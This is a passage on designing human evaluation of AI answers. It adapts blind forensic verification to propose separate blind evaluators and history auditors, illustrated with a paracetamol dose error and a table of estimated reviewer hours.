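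Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe how two fingerprint analysts could share a database search. One analyst runs the search and shuffles the possible matches. The other compares them without knowing how the software ranked them, records a conclusion, and only then sees the rankings. If the second analyst changes their mind because of the rankings, they must document and justify the change.

For AI answers, a blind evaluator would judge the final answer without the history, and an auditor would read the history to judge the model. The auditor's suspicions would not affect the verdict on any answer. The evaluator would also stay blind over time, which is impossible for someone who reads drafts every day.

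Complete separation would sometimes hide a fact that the blind evaluator needs. If the draft mentions a liver disease that the final answer ignores, the auditor has to tell the evaluator. Dror advises against withholding highly relevant information merely because it might also bias someone. The auditor could send the fact ("the medical record mentions liver disease") without the draft or any opinion about the model.

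### The paracetamol answer, step by step

A company could combine these ideas as follows:

1. **Blind verdict.** The evaluator reads the question and the final answer, then records a verdict, the faults they found and how confident they are about each point. A pharmacist would catch the 6 g here. If the revision had corrected the dose to 4 g, the evaluator would accept it without ever having seen the dangerous figure, so the draft could not cause a false alarm.
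2. **Passages to check.** The evaluator sees the claims that no critique examined, with sources. This step is for evaluators who don't know the limit. They would see 6 g beside the NHS figure of 4 g.
3. **Controlled changes.** The evaluator can add a fault if they can point to it in the final answer. The missing warning in the draft would not count, because the final answer contains the warning. To withdraw a fault they had been confident about, they would need a second evaluator to read the answer blind.
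4. **Audit.** The auditor reads the draft and the critique for the model judgement, and records the ingredient that the draft missed and the dose that the critique missed.
5. **Facts passed back.** If the auditor finds a relevant fact that the final answer leaves out, such as the liver disease, the blind evaluator considers it and updates the verdict.

The rules in step 3 make it easier to add a fault than to remove one, so they will lead to more false alarms as well as more hits. This is reasonable for medical advice but might not be for film recommendations.

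Here is what the arrangement might cost for 1,000 answers, with invented but plausible times:

| Task | Answers | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind verdict | 1,000 | 5 | 83 |
| Passages to check | 1,000 | 1 | 17 |
| Second blind reading | 30 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Audit of the history | 100 | 10 | 17 |

The total is about 119 hours. Judging the answers alone would take 83 hours, and having every evaluator read every history as well would take 250.

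The time saved comes from auditing only one history in ten. A sample of 100 is enough to reveal a common weakness in the model, but the auditor would miss about nine in ten cases where the draft mentions something like a liver disease and the answer does not. Auditing every history would raise the total to about 269 hours. It would take less time to have a monitor search all the histories for facts about the user that are missing from the final answer, and send only those cases to the auditor.
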